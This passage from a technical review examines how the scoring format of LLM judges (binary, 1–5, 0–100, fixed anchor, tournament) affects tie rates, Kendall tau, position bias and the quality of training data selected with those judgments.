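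The effective number of levels does not fully determine how often a program has to pick at random. DeepSeek had fewer levels with the fixed anchor than with the 0–100 scale, but also fewer ties for first place. This is probably because the anchor is itself one of the answers. It nearly always tied when compared with itself, while the other answers lost to it on average, so it often came first alone.

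### How much is true by construction

The format accounted for 97.0% of the variation in tie rates across the 15 combinations of format and judge, and the judge for only 0.4%. But a format with K possible verdicts has a tie rate of at least 1/K. A judge that can only accept or reject answers must therefore tie on at least 50% of random pairs, while a judge that scores from 0 to 100 could tie on as few as 1%.

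Subtracting these minimums from the published tie rates removes about 90% of the variation among the four formats with a fixed list of verdicts (all except the tournament). The format accounts for 54% of the remaining variation, the judge for about 5%, and particular combinations of the two, such as Qwen's uneven use of the 1–5 scale, for the other 41%. The 97% figure therefore mostly reflects the arithmetic that sets these minimums.

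The judges used 66% to 100% of the possible levels when they accepted or rejected answers or rated them from 1 to 5, but only 7% to 10% on the longest scale, 0–100. Arithmetic doesn't explain why they used so little of it. The pattern resembles the score concentration that Sato and colleagues found after alignment training, although this test included no base models for comparison.

These tie rates also depend on greedy decoding. If the researchers had averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, even the accept-or-reject format would have produced an almost continuous score. The experiment also doesn't show how the judges would have used the scales if allowed to reason first.

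The choice of judge mattered more for agreement with GPT-4's scores, where it accounted for 22% to 50% of the variation, depending on the measure. Nearly all of this came from Nemotron, which agreed less with GPT-4 in every format. Without Nemotron, the choice of judge accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, so the result depends on one weak model in a small group of judges.

### Why tau-b favoured the coarsest format

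The two versions of Kendall's tau ranked the formats very differently. Tau-a is the simple formula, and tau-b has a smaller denominator when there are ties. If the judge ties t of the n pairs and the reference ties u:

tau-b = tau-a × n / √((n − t)(n − u))

Suppose the correct order is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Tau-a is 0.67 and tau-b is 0.82, as in the earlier example of a tie between two of three stories. But a program that has to choose between the two accepted answers picks the best one only half the time.

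Tau-a describes this situation better. Breaking the tie at random produces either the correct order, with a tau of 1, or the order b, a, c, with a tau of 0.33, for an average of 0.67. Suppose another judge never ties and gives the correct order 70% of the time and b, a, c otherwise. Its average tau is 0.80 by either formula. Tau-b therefore gives the first judge a higher score, although the second picks the best answer much more often.

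The same thing happened in the experiment. The table shows DeepSeek's results, and Qwen's were similar. Picking at random would find the best answer, or one tied for best, 35.7% of the time.

| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Best answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1–5 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |
| Fixed anchor | 0.401 | 0.315 | 52.6% |
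| Tournament | 0.336 | 0.304 | 54.4% |

For the accept-or-reject format, tau-b is 2.5 times tau-a. Tau-b's smaller denominator can't easily explain the whole gap, because with four answers it raises tau by a factor of at most 2, and usually by much less. The rest probably comes from questions where the judge accepted or rejected every answer. Tau-b is undefined for these questions because its denominator is zero, so they are left out of its average, but they count as 0 in the tau-a average.

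In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) had already described this loophole in machine translation research. They sorted the detailed scores from an automatic measure of translation quality into a few broad groups. The average tau-b rose substantially, partly because difficult sentences no longer counted once all their translations tied. They recommend measuring the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly or correctly calls equal. This gives credit for correct ties, whereas Gondara and colleagues are concerned with ties between answers that the reference ranks differently.

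### Separating preference from position

In the fixed-anchor format, the anchor always came second. To test for position bias, the researchers took 500 answers per judge and also ran the comparison with the anchor first. They coded the verdicts from 2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better) and assumed:

average verdict with the anchor second = q + b

average verdict with the anchor first = −q + b

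Here q is the judge's preference for the other answer over the anchor, and b is its bias towards the first position. Swapping the answers changes the sign of q but not of b, so half the sum of the two averages gives b, and half their difference gives q. Zhang and colleagues use the same logic with log-odds. In the next table, q and b are the published estimates, and the averages are calculated from them.

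| Judge | Anchor second | Anchor first | Preference q | Position bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.85 | 0.19 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Qwen | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| Nemotron | 0.82 | 0.96 | −0.07 | 0.89 |

DeepSeek and Qwen leaned slightly towards the second answer, and Nemotron leaned strongly towards the first. A negative q is reasonable, since the anchor was usually better than average. The method treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced, which they may not be, especially near the ends of the scale.

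The researchers also had each judge compare each anchor with an identical copy. Nemotron called only 42.3% of these comparisons ties and on average rated the first copy almost "slightly better", with a mean verdict of 0.92. This confirms its bias without relying on the formulas. DeepSeek and Qwen called 95.8% and 99.6% of the comparisons ties, so this test could not show the bias of −0.33 found with different answers. A judge may call identical texts a tie and still be influenced by position when the texts differ, so this check alone could miss a bias.

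Other studies have also found biases in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on pairs of summaries and found that it only slightly favoured the second one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that when judges choose from a list of possible scores, GPT-OSS 20B favours the score listed first and Gemma 3 27B the one listed last. The size of the bias also varies between models. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B.

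### How a fixed schedule spoiled the tournament

The tournament included each pair only once, and the answer listed earlier in the data always appeared first. With four answers, the first one on the list therefore appeared first in all three of its comparisons, and the last one never did.

Suppose all four answers are equally good and every verdict consists only of the position bias from the previous table. The scores would be:

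| Position bias | First on the list | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (Nemotron) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| −0.33 (DeepSeek) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The real results followed this pattern. On questions with four answers, Nemotron's tournament picked the first answer on the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek's picked the last one 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures should be close to 25%, because an answer's place on the list was almost unrelated to its quality. Running each comparison in both orders would have balanced the positions but doubled the number of comparisons. Choosing the order of each pair at random would at least have stopped the bias from consistently favouring the same answers.

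The tournament's design therefore partly explains its low agreement with GPT-4's scores. Over the whole pool, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.30, compared with 0.53 to 0.72 for the 0–100 scale. A second cause is that a tournament compares an answer only with others to the same question, so the best of four bad answers can score as high as the best of four good ones. Comparing answers within each question is fairer, and on that measure DeepSeek's tournament picked the best answer 54.4% of the time, more often than the accept-or-reject format did.

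In the fixed-anchor format, all the other answers appear first, so a constant position bias raises or lowers them all equally and should mostly leave their order unchanged. But it can push them all above or below the anchor, whose score comes from a comparison with itself. The results also depend on which answer is the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), the results' correlation with human judgments was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst, depending on the judge.

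These faults explain why the experiment seems to contradict *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, where comparisons in both orders were more accurate than separate scores. The experiment doesn't show that a balanced tournament would be worse than a 0–100 scale.

### Training 66 models on the selected answers

Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's judgments to select training data. For each format, they kept the top answer to every question, breaking ties at random, and then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of these answers. This gave sets of 400, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. Other sets of the same sizes contained random answers or the longest ones. They trained the small model Qwen3 4B three times on each set and three times on the whole pool, for a total of 66 models.

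Each model answered 300 new questions. Four evaluation judges compared its answers, in both orders, with the ones GPT-4 had rated highest. When verdicts did not agree on a winner, the comparison counted as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was with the 2,000 selected examples than with 2,000 random ones.

| Format used for selection | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Olmo 3 7B |
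|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 1–5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| 0–100 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Fixed anchor | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Tournament | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

All 20 differences favour the selected data, and 18 are statistically significant. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the models' answers changed the gains by at most 1.3 points. A judge that reaches fewer clear verdicts pulls every win rate towards 50%, so Olmo's lower figures don't necessarily mean a smaller improvement. The advantage was less consistent in smaller sets. With 1,000 examples, only the 1–5 and 0–100 formats beat random selection according to three of the four evaluation judges, and with 400 examples no format did.

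*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six automated methods for choosing 10,000 training examples from 5.8 million. Three of them produced worse models on average than random selection did. None of the six used scores from an LLM judge, so the two studies don't conflict.

### An undetected difference is not equality

No format beat another according to more than one of the four evaluation judges. The formats may still differ in how well they select data, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more.

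Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains what counts as evidence of equality. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. Suppose a developer cares about differences of 5 points or more. If the confidence interval for the difference between two formats runs from −2 to 4 points, the formats are equivalent for this purpose. If it runs from −2 to 9, the result is inconclusive, even though both intervals include zero.

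The intervals in this experiment rule out only differences between formats larger than 6.4 to 11.3 points, depending on the evaluation judge. Most of the gains over random selection were no larger than that, so the experiment can't rule out that the choice of format matters about as much as selecting the data rather than picking it at random.

There is also some evidence of a real difference. Models trained on data from the accept-or-reject format did worse than those trained on data from the 1–5 format in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and set size, and worse than those from the 0–100 format in 11 of 12. If the 12 results were independent, doing worse in all of them would be very unlikely by chance. But they are far from independent, because the four judges evaluated the same models.

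The formats produced very different sets of examples. On average, the examples shared by two formats made up only 2% of their combined examples for sets of 400, and 15% for sets of 2,000. Gondara and colleagues conclude that the format largely determines which examples are selected. But random tie-breaking may explain much of this difference. With the accept-or-reject format, a program chooses the top answer at random for 78% of questions, so repeating the selection with the same format would also give a different set. The researchers don't report how much two such sets would overlap.

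The training may also have been insensitive to the data. Models trained on 400 random examples came within 2 points of those trained on all 15,406. The experiment had no untrained model for comparison, so it's unclear how much any of the training helped. Because the training data came only from DeepSeek's judgments, the experiment also can't show whether a weaker judge would have produced worse models.

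### Which scale agrees best with people?

Gondara and colleagues recommend the 1–5 or 0–100 format over accept or reject, and their judges agreed most with GPT-4 on the 0–100 scale. By contrast, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found that models agreed most with people on a 0–5 scale. In that study, 12 graduate students and six aligned models without reasoning rated the same 150 items on three scales. The table shows the agreement between the students' and the models' average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

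| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The two studies measured different things. The measure in the table, the intraclass correlation, depends on whether the ratings themselves match, not just their order. If people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the order is identical, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.77. A program that selects the best answer needs only the order, so a judge that rates every answer one point too high would not change the program's choice.

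The grading-scale study also allowed fractions, so a judge could give a 3.7 on the 0–5 scale. That scale is much finer than the whole-number 1–5 scale that Gondara and colleagues used, so both results could be right.

The gap between 0.853 and 0.840 is also small, and each task had only 25 items. When the researchers reran Gemini 2.5 Flash at different temperatures, its agreement on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. The evidence against the 0–10 scale is stronger, because that scale had the lowest agreement on five of the six tasks.

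In a newer study with reasoning models, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found slightly smaller errors with detailed scales. They had ten aligned models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales, and converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Ratings on the 0–1 scale (with two decimals) and the 0–100 scale were off by 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.55 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the reference was an average of 10 or 15 people's ratings, which often falls between two whole numbers.

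They conclude that the choice of model matters more than the scale. That holds for whether a judge rates too high or too low, but changing the scale moved the average rating slightly more (0.13 points) than changing the model did (0.11). Much of the scale's effect came from toxicity ratings on the −3 to 3 scale, where the judges probably read 0 as "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. Jo and colleagues found the same problem.

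Scores also depend on properties of a scale other than its number of levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini judge the same answers on many scales and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On a scale from 6 to 7, 16% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–5 scale, compared with 81.5% on an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2.
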